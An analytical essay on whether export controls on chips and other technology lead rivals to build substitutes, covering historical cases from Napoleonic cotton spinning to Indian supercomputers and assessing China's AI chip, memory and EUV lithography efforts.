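Several features of the November rule would worry Lind and Mastanduno. It extends licensing to chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the required reports are filed. A Malaysian company may reasonably suspect that the rule also serves its American competitors. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American licensing system. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In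 The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, and will immediately disrupt the business of Israeli chip designers that do not already have American approval.

The new rule expands controls, but it also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which had controlled the weights of some advanced models as well as chips. The new rule drops the control on weights. Because the government never enforced the old rule, exporters will mostly notice the new restrictions.

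China is also better placed than the Soviet Union was to divide such a coalition. Galeev and Sastry mention its control of rare earth minerals, which chip companies need, and its large trade with countries such as South Korea and the Netherlands. A government that supported CoCom would have lost a few machine-tool orders, but one that supports controls on China could lose a major export market.

### What leakage costs the buyer

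Supporters of controls can accept most of this and reply that leakage is still much worse for the buyer than an open sale. The smuggler charges for his risk, some shipments never arrive, and the manufacturer won't repair the ones that do. The VAX buyers presumably had to pay for shipping through South Africa, and they lost at least part of the shipment.

The higher price may matter less than the slow delivery. Suppose a developer has $3 billion and chips normally cost $30,000, so it can buy 100,000 and finish the run described above in 145 days. If smugglers charge 50% more, it can buy about 67,000 chips, and the run takes 217 days, only about ten weeks longer. But if the smugglers can bring in only 5,000 chips a month, the run takes about 14 months instead of five, even if the developer has enough money and uses every chip as soon as it arrives. The developer also has to house the chips,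 and a cluster of 100,000 uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which is difficult to conceal.

Legal sales are also much larger than the known smuggling cases. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in one quarter of 2026. The servers in the Singapore case were worth about a sixth of that. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That is more than four times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a whole year of smuggling.

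The reply works less well for rented computing. A data centre in Malaysia could buy chips openly at the normal price, install them in large clusters and get Nvidia's help when something broke. Its Chinese customers therefore avoided most of the problems that make smuggling a poor substitute for a sale. Unlike a smuggled chip, however, rented computing can be taken away. If data centres obey the November rule, Chinese developers will fairly quickly lose computing that they already use. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting it relaxed, but he would have less reason to complain if his company could easily replace what it rents.

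## Home-made substitutes after a refusal to sell

Critics of export controls argue that refusing to sell to a rival gives its manufacturers a protected market and so creates competitors. This is hard to test because governments mostly protect industries they already expect to do well. The best evidence comes from the Napoleonic Wars, when northern France lost access to cheap British cotton yarn and southern France largely kept it.

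### French cotton spinning

Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods in late 1806 to weaken Britain, not to help French spinners. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) uses the fact that his blockade worked much better in the north than in the south. French troops could often close the North Sea coast, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and from 1808 a revolt in Spain opened a land route into France. Yarn that used to cross the Channel now arrived through Gibraltar and Malta or, less reliably, through Gothenburg and the island of Helgoland. This raised its price sharply in Lille but only a little in the south.

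Juhász used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department, or administrative district, before and during the wars. She counted a kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land. On this measure, the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then looked at the number of mechanised spindles, the standard measure of spinning capacity, in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. Her basic equation is:

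spindles per thousand people = department effect + year effect + γ × ln(distance to London) + error

The department effect removes permanent differences between places, and the year effect removes anything that changed throughout the empire. Juhász estimates γ at about 33, so doubling a department's distance from London added 33 × ln 2, or about 23, spindles per thousand people. The number of spindles in the whole empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Most of the growth was in the north, while modern spinning firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt.

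Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, did not shift in the same way, so the north wasn't just doing better at everything. The state also gave the cotton industry little help. Napoleon disliked its dependence on imported fibre and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

The gains in spinning capacity lasted. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Total French capacity grew almost fivefold over the same period, so the protected departments roughly kept the share they had won. France still taxed British cotton goods after the war, which could have kept weak firms alive, but it also went from being a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter. The published version of *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) finds higher industrial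 output per person in the protected regions only until the second half of the nineteenth century.

However, Britain was so eager to sell yarn that its merchants smuggled it in, so this was not a refusal to sell. Britain did refuse to sell spinning machinery, which probably held the French back. In 1790 they had about 900 spinning jennies, an early type of spinning machine, compared with 18,000 in Britain. Juhász can't measure the effect of the machinery ban, because it applied to every department. But her result suggests that a seller that withholds finished products protects the rival's manufacturers, as Napoleon did, whereas one that withholds the machines for making those products also withholds what the manufacturers need to take advantage of the protection.

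France was also well prepared, with mechanics who could build the machines, some British workers to teach their use, and hundreds of machines already running before the Revolution. Juhász warns that where such conditions are missing, protection can be "an extremely blunt tool". She also says in *Testing the infant-industry argument* (Smith, 2018) that companies can now move technology and people around the world much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up faster than France did.

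### India's PARAM computers

In the 1980s India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor American supercomputer, for monsoon research. The US government thought it was too powerful and offered the one-processor X-MP/14 instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The minister K. Natwar Singh told India's upper house that the smaller machine had an identical processor and met India's needs, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987).

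India nevertheless set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988, with about $12 million and three years to build a computer that could do a billion operations a second. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* cites the delays over the Cray as a major motive. C-DAC had a 64-processor prototype in barely two years and delivered the full machine, called PARAM, on time in August 1991.

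The better-known refusal came later. Cray had built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years about how to stop India using it for nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up in December 1992, according to a Washington Post report of the time, reprinted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). By then, PARAM had been running for more than a year, so this dispute cannot have helped to start the programme, as the first one did.

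C-DAC linked up to 256 cheap processors and divided each problem among them, rather than copying the Cray, which relied on one or a few very fast ones. The processors were British transputers, which the American embargo did not cover, according to Geospatial World. India developed the rest of the machine, including more than a million lines of software, but still imported the chips, the most difficult component.

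The first PARAM had a theoretical speed of about 256 × 4.25 million, or 1.09 billion, operations a second. On real programs it reached 100 to 200 million. An X-MP processor could reach at most about 235 million, so the two machines were probably comparable on problems that were easy to divide. The Washington Post's claim that a later PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray presumably refers to theoretical speed.

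PARAM was much harder to use. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports a dispute about moving a weather program to it from the Cray that India had been allowed to buy. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the program at C-DAC before joining Cray's parent company, said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that PARAM had met the benchmarks even though the program had been written for a Cray. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute, but India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computer, was also planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work.

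Cray complained that the American government had created a competitor. PARAM was cheap, at $350,000 for a basic machine, but C-DAC had sold only 30 by 1996, four of them abroad. By then Cray was selling in India again. Washington had relaxed its supercomputer controls in 1993 and 1995 (Johnston, 1998). In 1998 C-DAC announced the PARAM 10000, which could do 100 billion operations a second. American computers were ten times as fast, according to *Giga hit or mega flop?* (Down To Earth, 1998).

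Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the sale, thought PARAM vindicated the refusal, since being able to make a pistol does not entitle anyone to buy an assault rifle. He had a point as long as Crays were better than PARAM. But the refusal also hurt non-proliferation, because Washington could not stop Indian engineers from using a PARAM for weapons work. The Cray at the Indian weather centre came with American supervision, and engineers who wanted it for urgent calculations on combat aircraft and missiles were reportedly turned away.

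### India's cryogenic rocket engine

India had a much harder time with the cryogenic engine it needed for a rocket that could put two-tonne communications satellites into high orbit. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust per kilogram than other propellants but must be kept at about −253 and −183 degrees Celsius until they burn.

India's space agency, ISRO, had begun work on such engines in 1971, according to Frontline, an Indian magazine. It dropped the project in 1974, later turned down a cheap French offer to teach it the technology, and started again in 1982. In November 1990 the government approved an Indian-designed engine, with a launch planned for 1995 or 1996. Two months later ISRO signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two finished rocket stages and the know-how to build more. It expected this to take six years, compared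 with 15 for an engine developed from scratch, and abandoned its own design.

The sale violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement between the United States and its main allies that restricts engines whose thrust multiplied by burn time exceeds 1,100 kilonewton-seconds. The Soviet engine produced about 75 kilonewtons of thrust and would burn for about 720 seconds in the Indian rocket, giving a total of about 54,000 kilonewton-seconds. S. Chandrashekhar, an official at ISRO headquarters, had warned that American sanctions were inevitable, but he recalls in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen".

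In May 1992 the United States banned trade with both agencies for two years. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million of work on a space station and access to the commercial launch market. Russia gave way in 1993 and withdrew the know-how, but it eventually delivered seven finished stages. This outcome was consistent with the Bucy panel's recommendations.

ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, predicted that India would have its own version by 1997, since it had already received some of the drawings and data. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) says his engineers privately expected to need at least ten years. The first Indian engine caught fire 13.7 seconds into a ground test in February 2000. A complete stage ran for the full 720 seconds in 2007, but the fuel pump failed on the first flight in 2010. Frontline's *Cryogenic success* (2014) describes the first successful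 flight, which put a 1,982-kilogram satellite into orbit on 5 January 2014.

The finished engine was at least as good as the original, and ground tests showed it could produce 27 per cent more thrust. But ISRO took two decades to develop it, even though it had working examples, Russian materials and a German-built hydrogen plant. The Space Review says that other countries took eight to ten years to master the technology.

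The refusal explains only part of this delay. ISRO had chosen to copy an engine with an efficient but complicated cycle, in which the gas that drives the pumps then burns in the main chamber. Its abandoned design had a simpler cycle, and ISRO returned to that cycle for its next engine, the CE20, because engineers could test the engine's parts separately. The CE20 flew successfully in 2017. ISRO also had Russian stages to launch in the meantime, so its own version was less urgent. If it had kept to its 1990 design and needed the full 15 years, it would have finished in about 2005.

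The delay probably did little to hold back Indian missiles. American officials worried that India would learn how to integrate rocket stages, but Ghoshal, in *India's GSLV Mark III*, points out that India already had long-range solid-fuel missiles, which are much better suited to the purpose. The refusal mainly hurt the Indian launch business.

### Chinese supercomputers after 2015

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to four Chinese institutions, which it accused of using supercomputers for work on nuclear weapons. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, had built Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, with Intel processors. The university had planned to roughly double the machine's speed with newer Intel chips, which it could no longer get.

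Sixteen months later, China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight. Its 40,960 Chinese processors did 93 million billion operations a second on the standard ranking test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2. Many commentators concluded that the refusal had backfired.

But TaihuLight must have been well under way when the refusal came, because 16 months is too short to design a new processor and build a supercomputer around it. The Sunway engineers had already installed a smaller machine with Chinese processors in 2011, and their organisation was not among the four on the American list. The refusal may still have brought them money and attention.

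Tianhe-2 is the better test. The university replaced the missing Intel chips with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, which it had also begun before the refusal. The upgraded machine reached the rankings in 2018 with about the theoretical speed planned for 2015. The refusal therefore delayed the university, Washington's actual target, by two to three years, but it delayed China as a whole very little because another Chinese centre had a faster computer by 2016.

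TaihuLight was also less useful than its ranking suggested. Its processors could do about 22 operations in the time they took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with about seven for the Intel chip that China had wanted. TaihuLight's processors therefore spent much of their time waiting for data. On a test that depends more on memory, it was slower than the older Tianhe-2. Chinese scientists still used it to win the main prize for supercomputer applications in 2016 and 2017, so it could do excellent work with enough programming effort.

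### American satellites after 1999

In the 1990s Chinese rockets launched American-made satellites, and American companies helped investigate several failed launches. Congress feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 it required the State Department to license exports of commercial satellites and their parts as if they were weapons, whoever the buyer was.

The substitutes came mainly from Europe, rather than from China building its own satellites for export. European companies designed satellites without American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free", a reference to the American arms regulations. Chinese launchers had lost most of their foreign business for about six years by the time a Chinese rocket launched the first of these satellites in 2005. But in 2013 the French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space stopped offering ITAR-free satellites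 after it emerged that they contained controlled American components.

The main dispute is over how much the controls hurt American manufacturers. One widely quoted estimate is that their share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 to 50 per cent after 1999. Another, popular with industry lobbyists, is that it fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The two estimates evidently cover different markets, and some of the decline in the second may predate the controls.

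Market share is a poor measure because customers order only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so each order shifts it by about five percentage points. The late 1990s were also an unusual starting point, because American companies were building dozens of small satellites for telephone networks that soon went bankrupt. European manufacturers were improving too. A US government survey estimated lost foreign sales at roughly $600 million a year in the mid-2000s, while the industry's trade association claimed about $2 billion. Even the lower figure is substantial, and Congress agreed in 2012 to relax the rules, though not for China.

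### Russian processors after 2022

Russia had chip designers but no factory suitable for making their best designs. By 2022 MCST had spent decades developing its Elbrus processors, and Baikal Electronics was designing chips based on technology from the British company Arm. Both relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make their best designs, but TSMC stopped supplying them after Russia invaded Ukraine.

MCST's designers still had their files, government support and customers under orders to buy Russian products. But Russia's most advanced large chip factory, Mikron, could only print features of about 90 nanometres, while the Elbrus-8S needed TSMC's 28-nanometre process. These labels are only a rough guide to size, but they suggest that the same circuit would need (90/28)², or about ten times, as much silicon. The Elbrus-8S covered about 320 square millimetres, so a Russian-made version would cover about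 3,300 square millimetres, and a lithography machine can usually print only about 860 in one exposure. To make the processor fit, MCST would have had to remove most of it, and the rest would have run more slowly.

In 2022 the Russian government was planning to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, about two decades after TSMC. Packaging chips is simpler than making them, but in 2024 the newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that more than half of a batch of Baikal processors had failed after a Russian company packaged them. Russian buyers could still use intermediaries to get foreign chips that were better than anything the Russian chipmaker Mikron could make.

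Iran has likewise not developed a competitive airliner, although American sanctions have kept it from buying new Western aircraft for most of the time since 1979. It assembled a small Ukrainian airliner from kits but gave up after crashes, and it has mostly relied on old Boeings and Airbuses kept flying with smuggled parts.

| Case | Prior effort | Time to a substitute | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
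| French cotton yarn, 1803–1812 | Several hundred thousand spindles | Capacity nearly quadrupled in 9 years | Good enough to export |
| PARAM | Small Indian projects | About 4 years after the first refusal | Comparable on suitable programs, but hard to use |
| Cryogenic engine | On and off since 1971 | About 20 years | At least equal to the Russian original |
| TaihuLight | Earlier Chinese processors and a 2011 machine | 16 months | Fastest in the world, with slow memory |
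| Tianhe-2 upgrade | Accelerator already in development | About 3 years | Close to the planned speed |
| Satellites for Chinese rockets | Established European makers | About 6 years | Good, but with some American parts |
| Russian processors | Decades of design work | No home-made equivalent known by 2025 | Far behind TSMC's versions |

The times in the table run from the refusal, so substitution looks fastest where engineers had started work earliest, most of all for TaihuLight.

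### Lewis's list

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, argues in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that American export controls have repeatedly created competitors. He cites machine tools, communications satellites, encryption software, computer chips, imaging satellites and drones. He republished the list during the debate about selling H200s to China. In *H200*, Lewis says the lesson is to "capture the market to advance US interests".

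Some of Lewis's examples are strong. Turkey built its own drones after the United States refused to sell it armed ones, and the Bayraktar is now a successful export. American encryption companies were losing customers to foreign rivals until Washington relaxed its rules around 1999, and they did very well afterwards. He also explains that limits on computer performance failed in the 1990s because ordinary chips soon passed them and buyers could combine many permitted chips into one powerful machine, much as C-DAC had done with its transputers.

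Lewis's other examples prove less than he claims. Japanese competitors had already taken so much of the American machine-tool market that Washington negotiated limits on their sales in 1986, the year before the Soviet propeller scandal became public. This weakens his claim that tighter controls after the scandal drove American machine-tool makers out of business. Israel was a pioneer of military drones in the 1970s, yet he counts it among the competitors that American refusals created. China makes a great many chips, as he says, but its government had been trying to build that industry for decades and would hardly have stopped if Intel had sold it everything.

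The more general objection is that Lewis picked cases where a domestic industry grew. His list leaves out Russian processors, Iranian airliners and the Soviet computer industry, which was subject to CoCom controls for its whole existence and never became a serious competitor to IBM. The Commerce Department approves most export applications, but it must have refused far more than six over the decades. Nobody has followed up a representative sample of those refusals to see how many led to a substitute. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies report, found that reliable figures on the effects of controls were very hard to obtain, and they haven't become much easier to find.

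Lewis does mention one kind of success, the controls on designs for parts of military jet engines. He thinks they worked because they focused on the know-how for making the parts as well as on the products. This point matters more than he allows, because it suggests that the success of controls depends on what a government withholds.

### When substitutes grow

The cases differ most in whether the builder could still get the component that was hardest to make. C-DAC could buy transputers from Britain. The first Bayraktars that Turkey exported had an Austrian engine and a Canadian camera. Russian designers had no alternative manufacturer for their best processors, because every company able to make them depended on American technology or feared American penalties. When a government refuses to sell a finished product but someone else sells the difficult components, the refusal gives its rival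 a protected market and the components allow the rival to supply it.

Prior effort matters nearly as much, but it also weakens the claim that a refusal caused the substitute. If engineers had already half-developed it, they would probably have finished anyway, though perhaps with less money and fewer customers. Of these cases, the French one gives the clearest evidence that protection itself made an industry grow, but it involved cheap machines that a good mechanic could build.

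Substitution is also easier when users can accept something different or worse. Indian scientists could use a computer that ran real programs at a tenth or a fifth of its theoretical speed, but a rocket can't reach orbit if its engine's fuel pump fails. This is probably one reason India took three years to build a supercomputer and twenty to build an engine, even though it had working examples only of the engine.

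Finally, the home market has to pay for more than one generation of the substitute, which matters most in fast-moving fields such as computing. French spinners sold an everyday product to millions of people, but C-DAC sold 30 machines in five years, and its customers began considering Crays again as soon as they could.

A recent American refusal shows how hard these conditions can be to meet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's two most advanced AI models, and the company temporarily withdrew them worldwide because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that all but a handful of countries can only partly replace such models with their own. The cost of developing the best models multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and the United States and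 China control about 90 per cent of the computing power. Most countries are more likely to adopt Chinese models with published weights than to train their own.

China is in a much stronger position than Russia or India was. It has a huge home market, long experience of designing processors, and a foundry, SMIC, that can make fairly advanced chips for companies such as Huawei. It meets most of the conditions for substitution, but it still can't buy the best chipmaking machines.

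## China's AI chips under export controls

Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion transistors. Chip copiers in Soviet times traced circuits from photographs, and at one transistor a minute, tracing the H200 this way would take one engineer more than 600,000 working years. Software does most of the tracing today, and much of the chip is a single block repeated over a hundred times, so a rich Chinese laboratory could work out the general arrangement at great expense. It would learn how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how the wires connect them.

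Nvidia publishes much of its chips' architecture for programmers, so rivals can imitate it without examining the chips under a microscope. For instance, Huawei's Ascend 950 can organise calculations the way Nvidia's CUDA software expects, according to Epoch AI.

As with the chips the Soviets copied, a sample doesn't reveal the manufacturing process, including how many chips TSMC threw away or how the memory maker bonded its stacks together. The software isn't on the chip either. A chip's layout works only on the process it was drawn for, and SMIC prints larger transistors than TSMC, so Chinese engineers would have to redraw the H200 from scratch even if they had a perfect copy of its layout.

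A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean companies. Huawei designed the chip, but foreign factories made the hardest parts.

Huawei's engineers were already good chip designers in 2019, when TSMC could still work for the company openly. That year, Huawei claimed that its first Ascend 910 did about twice as many 16-bit operations a second as Nvidia's best chip. Nvidia passed it within a year, but Huawei had little need to copy a chip when it could design one like this, though it did need a company to manufacture its designs.

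### SMIC takes over from TSMC

In May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. At the time, TSMC was making Huawei's newest phone processor on its 5-nanometre process. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Many people in Washington had thought this was impossible under the controls. CSIS concluded that the gap between China's best chip manufacturing and the rest of the world's had shrunk despite American efforts. Still, TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, and the processor in Huawei's new phone was made on an older class of process than the one in its 2020 phone.

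SMIC had no EUV lithography machines. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

width = *k* × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the process and is hard to reduce below about 0.3. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an NA of 0.33, so it can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. The finest lines on a "7-nanometre" chip are about 15 to 20 nanometres wide, so SMIC has to split each fine pattern between several DUV exposures and align them to within a few nanometres.

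This still works, but it is getting harder to improve. SMIC's latest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase that density by only about 20 per cent, and thinks TSMC will keep its twofold advantage until at least 2030.

### Yields and the size of a chip

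SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of chips that work. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says only that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC on equivalent processes. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield on its AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40 per cent. Huawei was using many dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC at the time, so that figure may not reflect SMIC's own yield.

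Low yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are bigger. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the die's area and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70 per cent of them work. The same density of defects would leave a yield of only 12 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print.

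Huawei seems to have designed its new chip around this problem. The 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes, the yield rises from 18 to 35 per cent, so each wafer gives about twice as much working silicon. But the new chip has less processing power than the old one by a standard measure. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire suggests that processing power also fell because SMIC may have made few or none of the earlier Ascend dies.

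TSMC made a large number of dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, on orders placed through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company that has denied doing business with Huawei. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, well above CSIS's figure of about 2 million. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers through these orders. At a rough price of $10,000 a wafer, that would be 50,000 wafers, and the higher count would require 58 good dies on each. That is plausible for dies this large, so the higher count could well be right. It was enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. For two years, then, Huawei's output reflected TSMC's weak checks on its customers as much as Chinese manufacturing.

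Patel and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expected SMIC to take over without much trouble. They estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives a lower estimate for 2025 of about 30,000 a month from all Chinese foundries, and says they plan to exceed 500,000 by 2030. To do that, they would probably need a huge number of foreign machines, or Chinese ones that don't exist yet.

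### High-bandwidth memory

Patel and colleagues thought the real shortage would be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. The rule had been widely expected. Samsung alone shipped 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month between announcement and enforcement. Including shipments from other suppliers, China obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues say distributors later sent more HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work.

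China's own supply comes mainly from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which is already the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory chips. HBM is considerably harder to make. CXMT has to drill tiny vertical connections through each chip, stack eight or twelve chips accurately, get the heat out and test the result, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. In October 2026 people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, was usable, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that CXMT was going ahead with production anyway because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory.

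The difference in quality at each step may be smaller than the difference between those yields. If one bad layer ruins a stack of eight, a yield of 70 per cent means each layer succeeds 95.6 per cent of the time, and a yield of 25 per cent means each succeeds 84 per cent of the time. CXMT could therefore improve quickly once its engineers find the main faults. But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are already making HBM4, the next generation.

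In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would not be able to make even a million AI chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. A year later it was on course for about 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates where their memory comes from:

| Ascend chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
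| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues expected China to have enough domestic HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which was nearly right. Their prediction went wrong because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. An AI model first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which mostly involves repeatedly fetching data from memory. The 950PR is built for the first step, so it can use memory like that in phones, with half the 910C's bandwidth. This is substitution, as with C-DAC's transputers. The chip is useful and Huawei can sell it, but it only does the first step well.

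Epoch AI inferred the smuggled share of the HBM from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls the result highly speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 will depend much more on CXMT.

### Controls on chipmaking tools

Controls on other chipmaking equipment have had more gaps than those on EUV machines. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop selling EUV machines to China, and none has been delivered. But the United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its other equipment rules on the understanding that their governments will adopt similar ones. Patel and colleagues found that the two governments often did so six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies used the time to order years' worth of machines. In 2025 ASML could still sell some SMIC plants a DUV model capable of making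 7-nanometre chips.

Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of these machines are for its own factories and some are for copying. SiCarrier, an equipment company that Huawei set up, takes foreign tools apart to build Chinese versions. The Bucy panel would have expected SiCarrier to learn little from taking tools apart, but the company can also run them every day and hire the manufacturers' former employees.

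Most packaging equipment is not under export controls, and Huawei wants to take advantage of this by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area without a finer process. The main machines for bonding the layers come from European companies that can sell them to China freely. Huawei says partial stacking increased density by 54 per cent in the first phone chip to use it, in 2026. Large AI chips are much harder to stack successfully. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about defects, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 per cent of two-layer chips made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to have stacked chips on a far better process in 2028.

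### The Chinese EUV machine

In an EUV machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML, and their surfaces must be accurate to less than a nanometre.

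A team in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Jacobs summarises their account in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The project is part of a six-year national programme that Huawei coordinates. The machine filled almost a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers on the team reverse-engineered parts of the company's design, and the team also took components from second-hand ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at online auctions. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

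*The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, another article by Jacobs, dismisses such a machine as a patchwork of scavenged parts that doesn't work. The two accounts are closer than their headlines suggest, since a machine can produce EUV light and still be useless to a factory. The sceptics' better argument is that ASML's know-how is spread across thousands of suppliers. Samuel Slater could memorise a whole cotton mill, but no engineer leaving ASML knows how to polish Zeiss's mirrors. China's main optics institute has passed EUV light through a working optical system, though its optics are reportedly less accurate than Zeiss's.

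The light source is another weakness. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV source and said that 90 per cent of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have had sources of 250 watts or more for years. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long as at 250, so a factory would get very few wafers a day from an extremely expensive machine. This source is separate from the Shenzhen prototype, which may be better or worse, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reached a similar view of the whole effort that month.

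ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology for mass production in about 2019. If China needed the same 13 years from its prototype, it would reach mass production in about 2038. It should be quicker because it knows which approach works and has people who have done it before, but ASML could buy the best parts in the world. A few working chips by 2030 seem possible, and mass production in the mid-2030s seems a fair guess. Analysts cited by UDN are more pessimistic and think catching up with today's technology would take at least ten years and perhaps fifty.

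### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes differ by a factor of four for 2025.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, US commerce secretary (all of China) | 200,000 | – |
| MERICS (Huawei's targets) | 400,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million |
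| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The second row comes from MERICS's *Despite Huawei’s progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave 805,000, and the lower figure looks like their forecast of how many chips Chinese HBM would support in 2026.

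The higher estimates for 2025 have held up better. The research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2025 alone and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Lutnick's figure of 200,000 may still be defensible if he meant only chips that China could make without TSMC's dies or foreign memory.

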